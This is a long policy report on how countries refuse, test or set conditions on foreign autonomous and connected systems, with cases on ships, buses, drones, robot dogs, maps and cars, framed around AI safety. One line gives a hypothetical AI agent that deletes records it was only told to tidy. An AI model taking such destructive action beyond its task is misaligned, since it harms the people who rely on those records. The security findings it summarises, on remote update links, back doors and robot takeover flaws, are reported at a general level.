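# How host countries refuse or condition foreign autonomous systems, and whether this can serve AI safety

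## What it means for a host country to refuse a foreign autonomous system

States decide which foreign machines may operate on their territory, and sometimes they refuse one that works well. In January 2024, the Chinese research ship Xiang Yang Hong 3 was due to start almost five months of deep-water exploration in the southern Indian Ocean. *Ban on foreign research vessels ends, Sri Lanka seeks no extension* (Bandara, 2025) reports that Sri Lanka refused the ship clearance and stopped research by all foreign ships in its waters for a year. The reasons Sri Lankan officials gave did not concern the ship's condition.

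Sri Lanka was the host country in this case, the state in whose territory or market someone wants to use a foreign system. China was the supplier country, the state where the system's maker is based or from which someone controls the system. An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings or takes in data and then acts without a person directing each step, such as a drone that flies its own route or an AI model that carries out a task on a computer. The Xiang Yang Hong 3 has a crew, so it is not autonomous, but governments use the same power, called entry control here, on ships and drones. Entry control is a host country's decision to admit a foreign system, admit it on conditions, or refuse it. A condition is a requirement that the maker must meet to enter or stay, such as storing data locally or passing a test.

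### Consent in the air, at sea and in orbit

In 1929 governments amended the Paris Convention, the air treaty of 1919, to bar aircraft capable of flying without a pilot from doing so over another member state without special authorisation. The 1944 Chicago Convention, still the basic treaty of civil aviation, kept the rule almost word for word as Article 8, on a proposal from India, according to *Legal perspectives on the cross-border operations of unmanned aircraft systems* (Fiallos Pazmino, 2019). An operator needs "special authorisation" from the state below and must keep to the terms of that authorisation. The state can therefore refuse outright or attach whatever conditions it likes. Article 8 also requires every member state to ensure that pilotless flights do not endanger other civil aircraft.

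In Article 8, "without a pilot" could mean only aircraft that nobody steers, or it could also include aircraft steered from the ground. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, takes the broader reading, which its assembly endorsed in 2004. A fully autonomous aircraft comes under Article 8 on either reading.

Limited evidence suggests that states grant most requests under Article 8. In 2016 ICAO's secretariat asked its members whether they had received such requests in the previous two years. Of the 61 states that replied, 26 had, and Fiallos Pazmino reports that about 80 percent of the requests succeeded. Only three refusals rested on something other than sovereignty, safety, security or domestic law. Most ICAO members did not reply, and the survey missed operators who never applied because they expected a refusal, so it may understate how restrictive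 states are. ICAO (2024) has since adopted common standards for remotely piloted aircraft, which should save host countries some of the work of assessing each aircraft.

Article 36 of the treaty, as published in *Chicago Conference* (2013), lets a government ban or regulate cameras on any aircraft flying above its country, and it sets no further conditions. Under Article 35, on cargo, a state that restricts ordinary goods for public order and safety must treat its own international flights and foreign ones alike, and may not interfere with apparatus that an aircraft needs for navigation. Cameras and navigation instruments were separate objects in 1944, but some drones now navigate by camera, and it is not obvious from the wording which article should take precedence for them.

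At sea the host's power weakens with distance from the shore. Foreign research in the territorial sea, the belt of up to twelve nautical miles along the coast, needs the coastal state's express consent on that state's own terms, according to the United Nations' *Marine Scientific Research* (2010), a guide for governments. Further out, in the exclusive economic zone that can reach 200 nautical miles and on the continental shelf, the researcher still needs consent, but the coastal state must normally give it for peaceful research that adds to general knowledge. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) it may withhold consent if the project

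- bears directly on natural resources;
- involves drilling into the shelf, explosives or harmful substances;
- involves artificial islands or fixed structures; or
- comes with inaccurate information about its aims, or from an applicant who still owes something from an earlier project.

The procedure is an unusually complete example of admission on conditions. The researching state sends a description of the project's aims, equipment, area, dates and person in charge at least six months ahead. The coastal state then has four months to refuse or to ask for more information. If it stays silent, the work may begin when the six months are up. During the voyage, the coastal state has the right to put its own scientists on board, where practicable, and to be told at once of any major change of plan. Afterwards it can ask for the results and for access to all data and samples. If the work departs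 from the description, the coastal state can suspend it, and can end it if the researchers do not correct the problem. The same conditions govern research equipment left in the water, which matters because autonomous platforms were already doing a growing share of the work, as the 2010 guide noted.

The treaty's weakness is that it does not define "research", although its negotiators tried for years to do so. In 1974 Trinidad and Tobago proposed stating in the text that nobody could draw a clear line between pure science and work with a commercial or military use. A seabed survey can be as useful to submarine crews as to oceanographers. Espionage is not among the grounds for refusal, although a coastal state could argue that a suspect voyage is not exclusively peaceful.

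Sri Lanka ran into this difficulty. The Chinese navy ship Yuan Wang 5 had docked at Hambantota in 2022 and the research ship Shi Yan 6 at Colombo in October 2023, and India feared that such ships could be used to monitor the region. Prime Minister Narendra Modi raised India's security concerns with the Sri Lankan president in July 2023. A one-year moratorium on research ships followed at the turn of the year and applied to all countries. The Independent's *Sri Lanka declares moratorium on research ships for a year* reports that, according to a foreign ministry spokesman, it would give local researchers time to catch up with their foreign partners. But the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *China-India Brief #242* quotes Sri Lanka's foreign minister as saying that the ships caused "serious diplomatic tensions" in an election year. Despite the moratorium's neutral wording, China protested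 that Colombo had acted at the behest of an outsider.

The ban also affected ships from other countries. Bandara's *German vessel to visit SL No research activities, only replenishment* reported that the German ship Sonne could take on supplies in Colombo but do no research. In 2024 the same foreign minister, Ali Sabry, said the ban would lapse because the government could not "only block China", according to The Maritime Executive's *Sri Lanka Phases Out Port Ban on Foreign Research Vessels*. A new government let it expire at the end of the year, reportedly because it breached the law of the sea. That objection seems right for the exclusive economic zone, where a coastal state is normally expected to consent to peaceful research, but it has little force in the territorial sea, where the state may refuse as it pleases.

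Sri Lanka itself bore the most measurable loss. The ban had ended, but officials had not finished the procedures that were to replace it, and a UN-flagged fisheries survey ship, the Dr Fridtjof Nansen, did not get clearance in time for its 2025 visit. By the time the president stepped in, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had sent the ship to Madagascar, according to *Sri Lanka ban halts crucial marine data collection*, an article on the science news site SciDev.Net. In a letter, the UN had put the loss at more than a million dollars in support, and the ship arrived only in March 2026, according to Climate Fact Checks' *After a Year of Delays, UN Research Vessel Dr. Fridtjof Nansen Returns* (2026). A government can announce a refusal quickly, but the permit system that should follow takes staff and time, and harmless applicants are held up in the meantime.

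Satellites show the limits of a host country's control over entry. Argentina and Brazil proposed in 1974 that a state should have to consent before anyone imaged its territory from space, and the Soviet Union later wanted the imaged state's approval before anyone distributed pictures sharper than 50 metres. Both proposals failed, as *Time for Improvement* (Kaiser 2016) describes. The UN General Assembly's 1986 principles give the imaged state access to the data about its territory at reasonable cost, but no veto. They are not binding and do not cover military satellites, which the two superpowers had long tolerated in each other. States surely lack a veto partly because a satellite needs nothing from the country beneath it, whereas a ship needs a port and a drone needs airspace, both of which the host controls. Software can resemble a ship or a satellite, depending on whether it must pass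 through a shop, network or device that the host can regulate.

### Four things to fear

Governments often speak of a foreign system as "a risk" without saying which of its capabilities worries them. Four are worth keeping apart:

- What the system collects. A survey ship charts the seabed; a car with cameras films every street it drives down.
- What it sends abroad. Recordings that stay on a server in the host country pose a smaller problem than the same recordings in the supplier country.
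- What commands it accepts from abroad. A maker that can update or switch off a machine from a distance could also do so on a government's orders, or lose the controls to a hacker.
- What it does on its own judgement, that is, actions that no person in either country chose. A self-driving car misreads a junction, or an AI agent deletes records that it had orders to tidy.

Collecting and transmitting data raises concerns about espionage and also privacy. Commands from abroad raise concerns about sabotage, or about pressure on the host during a dispute. AI safety, meaning the prevention of serious harm from AI accidents, misuse or loss of human control, mainly concerns the system's own judgement. Misuse fits there somewhat loosely, because a model that helps a user make a weapon has failed to refuse a request it should have refused.

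A remedy for one of these concerns can leave another untouched. The law of the sea gives the coastal state a copy of the researcher's data, which helps its scientists but does not protect secrecy, since the researcher keeps the data too. Sharing data would not have met India's complaint. Remedies can also work against each other. Cutting a machine's link to its maker removes a channel for sabotage, but also the one the maker would use to repair a dangerous fault or notice that someone was misusing the system. An official who treats espionage and AI safety as one problem may well protect against spying but make the machine less safe.

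### Origin, conduct and motive

Host countries draw up two kinds of rules. Origin-based measures depend on where a system is made or who owns its maker, while conduct-based measures depend on what the system does or can do, whoever made it. Article 8 of the Chicago Convention is conduct-based because it applies to aircraft that can fly without a pilot. Sri Lanka's moratorium falls between the two because it covered a specific activity, research, by all foreigners but not by locals.

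Origin-based measures have two advantages, despite their poor reputation among trade lawyers. They require no laboratory testing, and they address a hazard that no test can find, which is an order that the supplier's government has yet to give. If the fear concerns what a system sends abroad or whom it obeys, origin is a reasonable if crude guide, because the risk depends on who receives the data or gives the orders. It is a poor guide to the system's own judgement. A car that fails to see pedestrians in the rain is equally dangerous whether it comes from a friendly country or a rival. Origin-based measures also give the maker little reason to improve, because a safer product would still be foreign. A conduct-based measure lets the maker gain entry by meeting the host's requirements, which gives the host leverage, meaning the ability to change the maker's conduct by offering or withholding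 entry. However, somebody in the host country must be able to check that conduct.

A government may adopt either kind of measure for national security, for safety, or to protect local industry. It may have several of these motives at once and announce the one that sounds best abroad. Sri Lanka's stated aim of letting its own scientists catch up resembles industrial protection, but most outside observers saw a security measure, and the security concerns were largely India's. A measure adopted for mixed motives may still address a real hazard and prevent accidents. But mixed motives make it harder for others to trust a safety claim, which is one reason trade law limits the grounds on which a state may refuse foreign goods.

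### Why importers of AI have a say

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the strongest AI models, and nearly every other country imports them. Importers have little influence over how those companies train their models, but each decides what may run in its own hospitals, vehicles and government offices. If safety conditions on imports could change what the companies do in their home countries, importers would help make advanced AI safer.

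Refusing a foreign AI model may not fully protect a country, for two reasons. First, some models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and run them. A government has almost as little power to keep such a model out as it has to stop a satellite from passing overhead. Second, the worst AI accidents might cross borders. A host country that refuses a dangerous model protects its people from local use of it, but they remain exposed if the same model causes a disaster elsewhere. To reduce that risk, refusal would have to lead the maker to build or release the model differently. One small market may not be worth that trouble to the maker, but several importers acting together might be.

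An official assessing a foreign system therefore has to ask first what it can do and whether inspection or testing can establish that. Conditions on storage and transfer may be enough if the hazard lies in data, while a system whose behaviour is the hazard can go through an approval procedure before anyone switches it on. Refusing a system because of where it was made, or who owns its maker or suppliers, comes after that, for hazards that neither conditions nor tests can address. AI models go through the same steps, though software is easier to copy and harder to stop than a drone or a car. The official then has to consider whether the maker will change anything in response, whether the measure protects the public or only local firms, and finally whether to act alone or with other importing countries.

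## Finding out what a foreign system can do: inspection and testing

An official who suspects a foreign machine usually starts with little more than the maker's description of it. The host country can investigate further in several ways, but the deeper methods cost more and require either highly skilled staff or the maker's cooperation.

### From paperwork to source code

Inspectors normally begin by reading manuals, certificates, patents and contracts, and sending the maker questions. The consultancy EY did this in 2026 for Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, whose routes run mostly on Chinese electric buses. According to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*, the Chinese maker Yutong scored 100 percent for "documented alignment" on software updates. EY did not test a bus, so the score describes Yutong's paperwork. Certificates can have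 the same weakness. *Lion Cage*, a presentation by Indstøy and Tjomsland of their Norwegian project on the security of connected vehicles, points out that cybersecurity certification for such vehicles covers the maker's process but does not test the result.

Watching network traffic shows what a device does in practice. The Lion Cage team, about ten experts, collected two and a half years of data from Tor Indstøy's own car, a Chinese NIO ES8. The car sent and received data around the clock, even when it seemed to be off. About 90 percent of the packets went to China, and 70 percent were heavily encrypted in a protocol the team did not know. The team learned where the data went but mostly not what it contained, and could not tell from packet counts whether the car was sending status messages or video.

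Traffic monitoring also misses a function that stays idle until someone abroad activates it. Testers can look for such functions by taking the device somewhere no outside signal reaches, such as a shielded room or a mine. Any transmission they detect there comes from the device, and they control which signals it receives.

The next step is to copy and decode the firmware, the software stored in the device's chips. This can expose built-in passwords, hidden accounts and functions that never ran during the test, but it is slow, and encryption can defeat it. Source code, the readable text from which the maker builds the firmware, is easier to review, but only the maker can supply it, and the reviewer still has to confirm that the device runs the same code. The results apply only to the version tested. If the maker later updates the software remotely, testers have to check at least the changed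 parts again.

### A Chinese bus and a Dutch bus inside a mountain

In the summer of 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and surrounding Akershus, had the Lion Cage team examine two electric buses, a new Yutong and a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands. Fortune (2025) reported that the testers drove the buses into an underground mine to cut off external signals. They wanted to know whether the maker could stop the buses, or threaten to, and whether the buses could serve as a mobile surveillance network.

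The Yutong bus could receive software updates and diagnostic commands from its maker over the mobile network. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that this link, through a Romanian SIM card, reached the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus had no remote updates, and its critical systems were cut off from the internet. The team also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, which its provider has since fixed. A criminal or a third state could have used those flaws to attack the same channel without Yutong's help.

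Ruter reported no case of anyone using the link to stop a bus. It also announced that the buses' cameras were not connected to the internet. But according to Indstøy and Tjomsland's slides, the exterior cameras were isolated while the interior cameras, on both the Dutch and the Chinese bus, were connected online to a partner company in Sweden. Viseth (2026), in *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa*, reports that data meant for storage in Germany also ended up in China. Ruter's summary does not mention this, and Viseth does not specify which data.

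Yutong disputes the central finding and says remote control is "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. Yutong added that it keeps European data on servers in Frankfurt, and that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. The dispute may be partly about wording, since nobody showed that Yutong could steer a bus from abroad, and Ruter claimed only that Yutong could disable one. But Yutong and Ruter contradict each other on whether the link reaches the power controls, which an independent laboratory could settle by testing the same model of bus.

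The comparison between the two buses is the weakest part of the test. Norway's bus industry objected in a statement (transport.no, 2025) that Ruter had compared a new Chinese bus with an old Dutch one, and that a new European bus would have contained many of the same components. The objection is fair, because the test gives good evidence about the Yutong but cannot show that Chinese buses are more exposed than European ones of the same age.

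### What Ruter and Denmark did next

Ruter kept its Chinese buses. It promised firewalls that would keep control local and stricter security requirements in future purchases. The Yutong bus had only one route between its critical systems and the outside world, so Ruter expected to isolate the bus easily. Ruter also planned to delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reached the bus.

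A year later, in September, Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) wrote in *ITS Norway mener* that, contrary to popular belief, removing the SIM card is not enough to block remote access. Arild Tjomsland had been one of the testers. The test had never demonstrated removing the card. The team had only suggested disconnecting the communication module that holds it, and trials were due that autumn. Updates are encrypted and controlled by the maker, so Ruter may not learn much by holding them back. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite signals are other ways in, and a maker could hide an e-SIM, a SIM built into a chip, where no mechanic would see it.

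Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) admits to the same gap. In its August 2026 consultation paper, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse*, it wrote that it knew too little to judge technical fixes, and it has asked the roads authority to study them. In the meantime it proposed guidance on purchasing. If no measures are taken, the roads authority expects about 60 percent of Norway's buses to come from countries outside the country's security partnerships by 2033. The ministry wants a substantial share of county buses to come from partner countries. It also proposed a possible security exemption from the rule that new city buses must be emission-free, which had pushed buyers towards Chinese models.

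Denmark's inquiry began in August 2025, when Movia wrote to the Danish civil protection agency to ask whether Chinese electric buses carried special risks. The reply appears in Økonomiforvaltningen's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), a briefing for Copenhagen politicians. The agency knew of no electric bus that anyone had disabled remotely. It warned that any component could contain flaws, whoever made it, and that a flaw in a shared component might let an attacker disable much of a fleet at once. In November 2025, 262 of the 613 buses that Movia needed on a weekday were made by Yutong.

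Movia could do little about a bad result. Its contracts can run for 14 years, the last one ends in 2041, and it cannot demand new buses partway through. It estimated that European buses would add 2.2 to 4.5 percent to operators' costs, and it was unsure whether Danish law let it choose buses by origin. When it released EY's assessment in September 2026, it said the review gave no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk. Eleven days later Hemmer-Hansen (2026), in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*, reported that Movia would tighten its security, including through clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and incident reporting. A host in Movia's position would do better to test before signing, when it can still make local control of updates a term of the contract.

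### Drones and robots under audit

Auditors have repeatedly examined the drones of DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones. Kivu Consulting, which DJI hired, studied the company's drones, apps and servers in 2018 and concluded that users decided whether photos, video and flight logs left their devices. In 2019 the Idaho National Laboratory tested DJI's Government Edition, which is built to keep data on the device, for the US Department of Homeland Security and found no leaks. In 2020 Booz Allen Hamilton tested two Government Edition models and a Mavic 2 Enterprise for PrecisionHawk, an American drone company, and found no evidence that data went to DJI or to China.

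The French security firm Synacktiv took apart DJI GO 4, the Android app that controls many DJI drones, and reported in July 2020 that it could update itself without going through Google's app store and could install other software on the phone. The app had also collected identifying numbers from the phone. The American firm GRIMM confirmed the findings. Both firms were working for a defence and public safety technology company that they did not name. DJI answered that the update function stopped people from flying with tampered apps, and neither firm showed that DJI had abused it. In 2023, academics at Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA research centre reported 16 further flaws, some of which let an attacker crash a drone in flight. DJI fixed them before publication.

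What the auditors examined explains more of the difference between these audits than who paid for them. The audit DJI paid for was favourable, but so was the US government's. Most of the reassuring audits tracked where data went, often on a special edition that ordinary buyers do not own, whereas Synacktiv examined what the app could do if DJI decided to use it differently. Both findings can be true of the same product. The United States later banned new foreign drones regardless.

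In 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that the Go1, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree, shipped with an undocumented remote-access service. Anyone with the right key could use it to reach robots that were online. In September they published a flaw in the Bluetooth function that connects several newer Unitree models to Wi-Fi. The robots shared one encryption key, and an attacker who had it could insert commands into the network settings and take full control. An infected robot could then infect others within Bluetooth range. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems. The Spanish firm Alias Robotics found that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent status data to servers in China every five minutes without telling its owner.

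The Go1 service could have been a deliberate back door or a leftover maintenance tool, and the firmware would look the same in either case. Unitree's intent hardly matters to a buyer at first, since strangers could use the service either way, but it matters a good deal to a government deciding whether to demand a repair or shut the company out.

### India's camera tests

Since April 2025, India has required this kind of testing for internet-connected surveillance cameras. Makers, Indian or foreign, must have each model pass tests at an approved laboratory before selling it. They submit the hardware and software, along with reports from tools that scan the source code, and the laboratory can demand the code itself if a camera uses a proprietary communication protocol. Testers check the encryption, the protection against malware and whether the casing resists tampering. Officials may also inspect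 factories abroad. The rules name no country, but India adopted them largely because its officials were worried about Chinese cameras.

The laboratories could not keep up. Reuters reported that on 28 May 2025, seven weeks after the start, 342 applications were pending. The laboratories had finished testing for 35 applications, only one of them from a foreign company. In April, makers had asked for a delay, which the government refused. Hanwha of South Korea warned of losses in the millions of dollars, and Vivotek of Taiwan said that projects would stop. Infinova, a Chinese-owned firm, complained about having to share source code, undergo repeated factory audits and retest after firmware upgrades.

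The last complaint is about retesting, the most useful part of the scheme, because only retesting keeps a certificate accurate after the maker changes the software. But an urgent security repair may have to wait in the same queue as a new model, while cameras with a known security flaw stay in use. India could shorten the delay by letting repairs through at once and checking them afterwards, though it would then be trusting the maker for some weeks. The May 2025 figures don't show whether foreign firms fared badly because they applied late or because the process favoured local ones, but they do show that a host that makes testing compulsory before it has enough testers refuses nearly everybody for a while.

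### Capability without evidence of intent

Even a well-staffed laboratory cannot test an update that the maker has not written yet. The problem grows as machines take over more of the driving. Ruter's experts compared the functions of today's buses to those of a 2016 car, and Indstøy and Tjomsland expect the next generation to tie cameras and controls together so closely that nobody can isolate them. Testing has the same limit for an AI model that runs on its maker's servers, because the maker can replace the model overnight.

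Inspection also cannot show what a maker or its government intends to do with a remote link. Officials and researchers therefore disagree over whether the capability alone justifies refusing a system. A commentary from RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, treats remote updating itself as a national security risk. The argument has some force, because a threat to stop a city's buses could work without being carried out, and the buses would already be on the road by the time the intent became visible. Linda Kristine Tang of Norway's national security authority raised a practical concern with Viseth, that buses a government plans to use in an evacuation have to run on the day.

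Remote access is nearly universal in new vehicles and mostly useful, since it lets makers repair faults quickly. The Norwegian ministry accepts that the weakness applies to modern buses in general, whatever their origin or fuel, and thinks Chinese actors are unlikely to attack their own country's vehicle brands. A host that refused every vehicle with a remote link would have to turn away most new cars and lorries, including those of its allies.

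The stronger case for refusal also considers who could order the maker to use the link and how much would stop if the maker did so, neither of which a laboratory measures. Norway's security authority considers the opportunity for harm greater when almost the whole supply chain is in a country outside Norway's security partnerships. The American rule on connected vehicles uses ownership and suppliers as criteria for a similar reason. For a single bus on a quiet route, controlling the update channel is probably enough. With 262 buses from one maker, the potential loss is far larger, and a host can limit it by buying from several makers, even without knowing what any of them intends.

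## Setting conditions on data: maps, street images and foreign cars in China

A host country worried about what a foreign system records can admit the system but restrict the recording. It can forbid certain pictures, require the maker to blur them, keep the files on local servers, or let only a local firm collect the data. These are the mildest forms of entry control, because the product stays on sale. They address what a system collects and sends abroad, but not remote commands or the system's own decisions. Governments have long set such conditions on maps, and they now set them on cars too, because a car that films the road to drive is also surveying it.

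### Google and the Korean base map

South Korean law requires the transport minister's approval to export any map more detailed than 1:25,000. Google wanted to export the state's 1:5,000 base map, on which one centimetre stands for 50 metres, and said it could not offer full driving and walking directions without it. The government refused in 2007 and 2016. The Korean War ended in an armistice without a peace treaty, and officials feared that precise maps would expose military sites. *Experts doubt Google's blurring tactic can resolve Korea's security concerns* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025) cites experts who say a map at this scale is accurate enough to aim artillery.

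Google applied a third time in February 2025. The review body, which includes the defence, foreign and trade ministries and the intelligence service, put off its decision three times that year. Google agreed to blur sensitive sites and remove coordinates, but would not build a data centre in Korea. On 27 February 2026 the review body approved the request without the data centre. *MOLIT Grants Conditional Approval for Export of Google's High-Precision Maps* (Financial News, 2026) sets out the conditions. *정부, 구글 지도 반출 조건 이행 확인…국외 이전 수순* (박, 2026) describes what officials found when they checked compliance on 13 November.

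| Condition | Hazard | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google uses only security-processed satellite and aerial images of Korea, and hides military and security sites in Street View and in old Google Earth images | Pictures that reveal the layout of bases | Google has masked the sites it could identify itself and deleted Street View inside them and within 50 metres of their boundaries. Government-processed images will follow |
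| Google's worldwide services show no coordinates for places in Korea | Aiming of artillery or drones | Officials found no coordinates on web or mobile. Google blocks any app update that would bring them back |
| A Korean partner processes the raw data on its own servers in Korea | Loss of control over sensitive details | Google signed the contract on 31 August |
| Only base maps and transport data leave the country, after government review. Contour lines stay | Terrain data that would help an attacker | The permitted data include road names, lane counts and speed limits. Export has not begun |
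| Google sets up an emergency "red button" and stations a responsible officer in Korea | Threats that appear after approval | Google will appoint the president of Google Korea |

The image condition gives the local partner a real security task. The government will send its processed pictures through a Korean company so that it does not have to give Google the position and size of every base. Google must load the pictures unchanged. But an altered patch can reveal a base to anyone who compares it with an unaltered satellite picture from another supplier, and Korea has no veto over those suppliers. The conditions stop Google from being a free and convenient targeting aid, though they probably do little to hinder a hostile army that has access to satellite images.

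Naver Map and Kakao Map, the leading Korean services, already used 1:5,000 data, so precision alone cannot have been the objection. Google may have had such data too. The Asia Business Daily's *High-Precision Map Export Approved Under US Trade Pressure* reports that Google was already using 1:5,000 data from the Korean navigation service TMAP, which had passed a security review, whereas Korea JoongAng Daily and 정 (2026), in *20년 만에 지도 반출⋯구글, 韓 서비스 강화 추진*, put Google's existing data at 1:25,000. Whichever report is right, the dispute was about who held the data and under whose law. In line with this, the review body argued that processing by a partner subject to Korean law would let the authorities keep effective control after approval.

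### Tariffs, taxes and the loss estimate

Google had improved its offers since 2016, and Washington had also gained stronger means of pressure. The US Trade Representative had for years listed the map rule as a trade barrier, and in November 2025 Korea promised to ease transfers of location data. Then the US Supreme Court struck down President Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs, and the administration turned to Section 301, a law that allows tariffs on countries the US judges to trade unfairly. Moon (2026), in *Korea clears exporting map data for Google, ends 19-year dispute*, attributes the timing to this pressure and quotes an official who hoped for "a positive spillover into other areas" of relations with Washington. Google's security concessions made approval defensible, but they do not explain why Seoul dropped its demand for a data centre, which Google had refused throughout. Seoul probably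 did so because of the trade dispute. The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* quotes an American trade report that called the data-centre demand discriminatory.

The dispute over the data centre was largely about tax. Yoo Ki-yoon, a former director of the state mapping agency, said in The Star's *Why you can’t use Google Maps in S. Korea* (2026) that a Korean data centre could expose all of Google's Korean business to closer tax scrutiny. Google Korea reported revenue of 386.9 billion won for 2024, while a business professor estimated the company's real Korean earnings at between 4.8 and 11.3 trillion won. Yoo thought Seoul had no reason to "say yes for free" and could wait until Google found it worthwhile to build locally. Seoul gave its approval two weeks after the interview appeared.

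Korean map companies predicted heavy losses. The figure they cite most comes from Jeong Jin-do of the Korea National University of Education, who used a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates an economy where prices and output adjust until markets balance. Jeong compared exporting the maps with not exporting them across eight sectors, including mapping, platforms, mobility and construction. In the simulation, exporting them cost between 150.68 and 197.38 trillion won over the ten years to 2035, according to Digital Today (2026). Most of that was damage to domestic industry, and the damage began to surge around 2029.

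The range depends on how much of the market foreign services win, which is disputed. The total counts only costs, and Jeong separately calculated that export would need to bring benefits of 21 to 33 trillion won a year to break even. The lower estimate comes to about 15 trillion won a year. That is more than fifty times the annual revenue of TMAP Mobility, the company behind Korea's second most popular map app, so nearly all of the loss must come from knock-on effects in other industries. Yoo seems right to dismiss both this study and a paper cited by Google that estimated gains of 18.46 trillion won, on the grounds that nobody can separate the effect of maps from that of advertising, commerce and navigation.

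The complaint about public money has a firmer basis, though its best-known figure looks wrong. An official at a surveying company said that Korea spends 150 billion won a year on precision maps. The Asia Business Daily's *Junho Jung Urges Caution on Overseas Transfer of High-Precision Maps* cites government data that put spending at 670 billion won over about 30 years, with 30 billion a year for updates. Bizhankook reports 154.5 billion won for 2020 to 2024, so the official may have mistaken a five-year total for an annual one.

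### After the approval

Google is expected to receive the first data in early 2027, so nobody can yet measure the effect on Korean firms. In October 2026 Naver Map had 31.2 million monthly users and Google Maps had 10.5 million, according to *Google complies with Korea's security requirements for high-precision map data* (The Korea Times, 2026). Both had grown since early 2025. Google has promised a cooperation programme with Korean spatial-data companies, most of which are very small.

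The Korean company TMAP Mobility has already gained. In March 2025 it argued alongside Naver and Kakao against giving Google the data, but according to industry sources it is now the partner that will process them. It may soon have a foreign owner. Lee (2026), in *Goldman Sachs eyes Tmap Mobility acquisition by year-end*, reports that Goldman Sachs wants 60 to 70 percent of the company. Korean privacy rules would still bind TMAP after a sale, as 박 (2026) explains in *외국 자본에 매각되는 티맵, 이용자 데이터 임의 반출 불가능*. The announced map conditions depend on servers in Korea and a partner under Korean law, so a sale would not obviously breach them. But officials who relied on the partner being Korean-owned would have to reconsider the arrangement.

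Apple has a similar request pending. People in the industry expect Chinese companies to follow and fear that Seoul will have no grounds to refuse them. Parliament's research service had already proposed writing the approval criteria into law, including blurring, domestic servers and the removal of coordinates. Written criteria would make it easier to treat applicants alike and harder to trade approval for something else.

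### Street View in Germany and India

Germany left part of the decision to households. In 2010, under pressure from the public and Hamburg's data protection authority, Google let residents of the first 20 cities it planned to cover have their homes blurred before it published any pictures. About 244,000 households, just under 3 percent of those in the cities, asked for this, and one tenant's request was enough to blur a whole apartment building. Google released the pictures that November and stopped adding new ones the following year. A Berlin court had just ruled in its favour, so the work of handling objections is a more likely reason for stopping than the law. Google did not publish new German street images until 2023, when anyone who still wanted their home blurred had to ask again.

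The opt-out covered only the pictures. The Hamburg authority's questions about what the Street View cars were collecting led Google to admit in May 2010 that they had also picked up fragments of private traffic from open Wi-Fi networks. The authority later fined Google 145,000 euros. It would have missed this more serious intrusion if it had negotiated only over the photographs, which the public had objected to.

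India at first refused to let Google photograph its streets. Police in Bangalore stopped Google's cars in 2011, and in 2016 the government rejected a plan to photograph the whole country after security agencies objected. One reason, according to a Korean mapping executive at the forum covered by Digital Today, was that the terrorists who attacked Mumbai in 2008 had used Google Maps.

India changed its approach with guidelines on geospatial data in February 2021. Indian companies no longer needed prior approval to make maps. Foreign companies, and Indian companies under foreign control, may not create or own data finer than one metre horizontally and three metres vertically. Indian entities may, but they must store and process it in India. A foreign company can license the finer data only to serve customers in India, and only through an interface that keeps the data off its own servers. The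 guidelines reserve street-level photography for Indian entities at any accuracy.

Street View returned to India in July 2022, in ten cities. Two Indian companies, Genesys International and Tech Mahindra, took the photographs, own them and license them to Google. The guidelines put Indian companies in charge of taking the pictures, but people anywhere can still view them online. India gained control over who drives past a base with a camera and who keeps the raw files. That control has some security value, but security justifies a list of places where nobody may film more clearly than it justifies reserving the entire business for Indian firms.

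### Surveying by car in China

China applies similar ideas to every car with cameras and a positioning system. For a foreign carmaker the rules work in this order:

1. The Surveying and Mapping Law, revised in 2017, allows foreigners to survey in China only with official approval and together with a Chinese partner. Companies need a special licence to make navigation maps, and foreign-invested companies cannot hold one.
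2. In August 2022 the Ministry of Natural Resources declared that a company is surveying if it collects, stores, transmits or processes the coordinates, images and laser scans that a smart car gathers about its surroundings. Responsibility falls on the carmaker or software supplier, not on the driver. A foreign-invested company must commission a licensed Chinese firm, which then handles the data.
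3. Rules on vehicle data, in force since October 2021, define a class of "important data". It includes traffic and location data from military zones and government sites, video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates, and personal data on more than 100,000 people. Companies must keep such data in China and may export them only after a security assessment.
4. The same rules urge companies to process data inside the car where possible and to leave cabin recording off unless the driver turns it on.

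The 2022 notice changes a foreign carmaker's position the most. Driver-assistance systems improve by learning from road video, and under the notice a foreign carmaker cannot gather that video by itself. The carmaker needs a Chinese licence holder, and some licence holders, such as Baidu, are technology companies with their own driving software.

### Tesla under the Chinese rules

In March 2021 the Chinese military barred Teslas from its compounds because of their cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded that the company would be shut down if it used its cars to spy. Tesla announced local storage of Chinese vehicle data that May and finished a Shanghai data centre in October, according to 智通财经's *等了五年迎关键进展* (2026). Restrictions continued, and in summer 2022 the seaside town of Beidaihe, where Chinese leaders hold an annual retreat, barred Teslas for two months.

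Officials could then rely on more definite evidence from a test. In April 2024 the Chinese carmakers' association and the national computer emergency centre published a list of 76 models from six makers that had met its four data requirements. The cars had to anonymise faces filmed outside, collect no cabin data by default, process cabin data on board and tell users clearly about the processing. Tesla's Shanghai-built models were on the list, and Tesla said local authorities had lifted restrictions on its cars. Reuters reported in the same week that Tesla would use Baidu's mapping licence to collect data on public roads.

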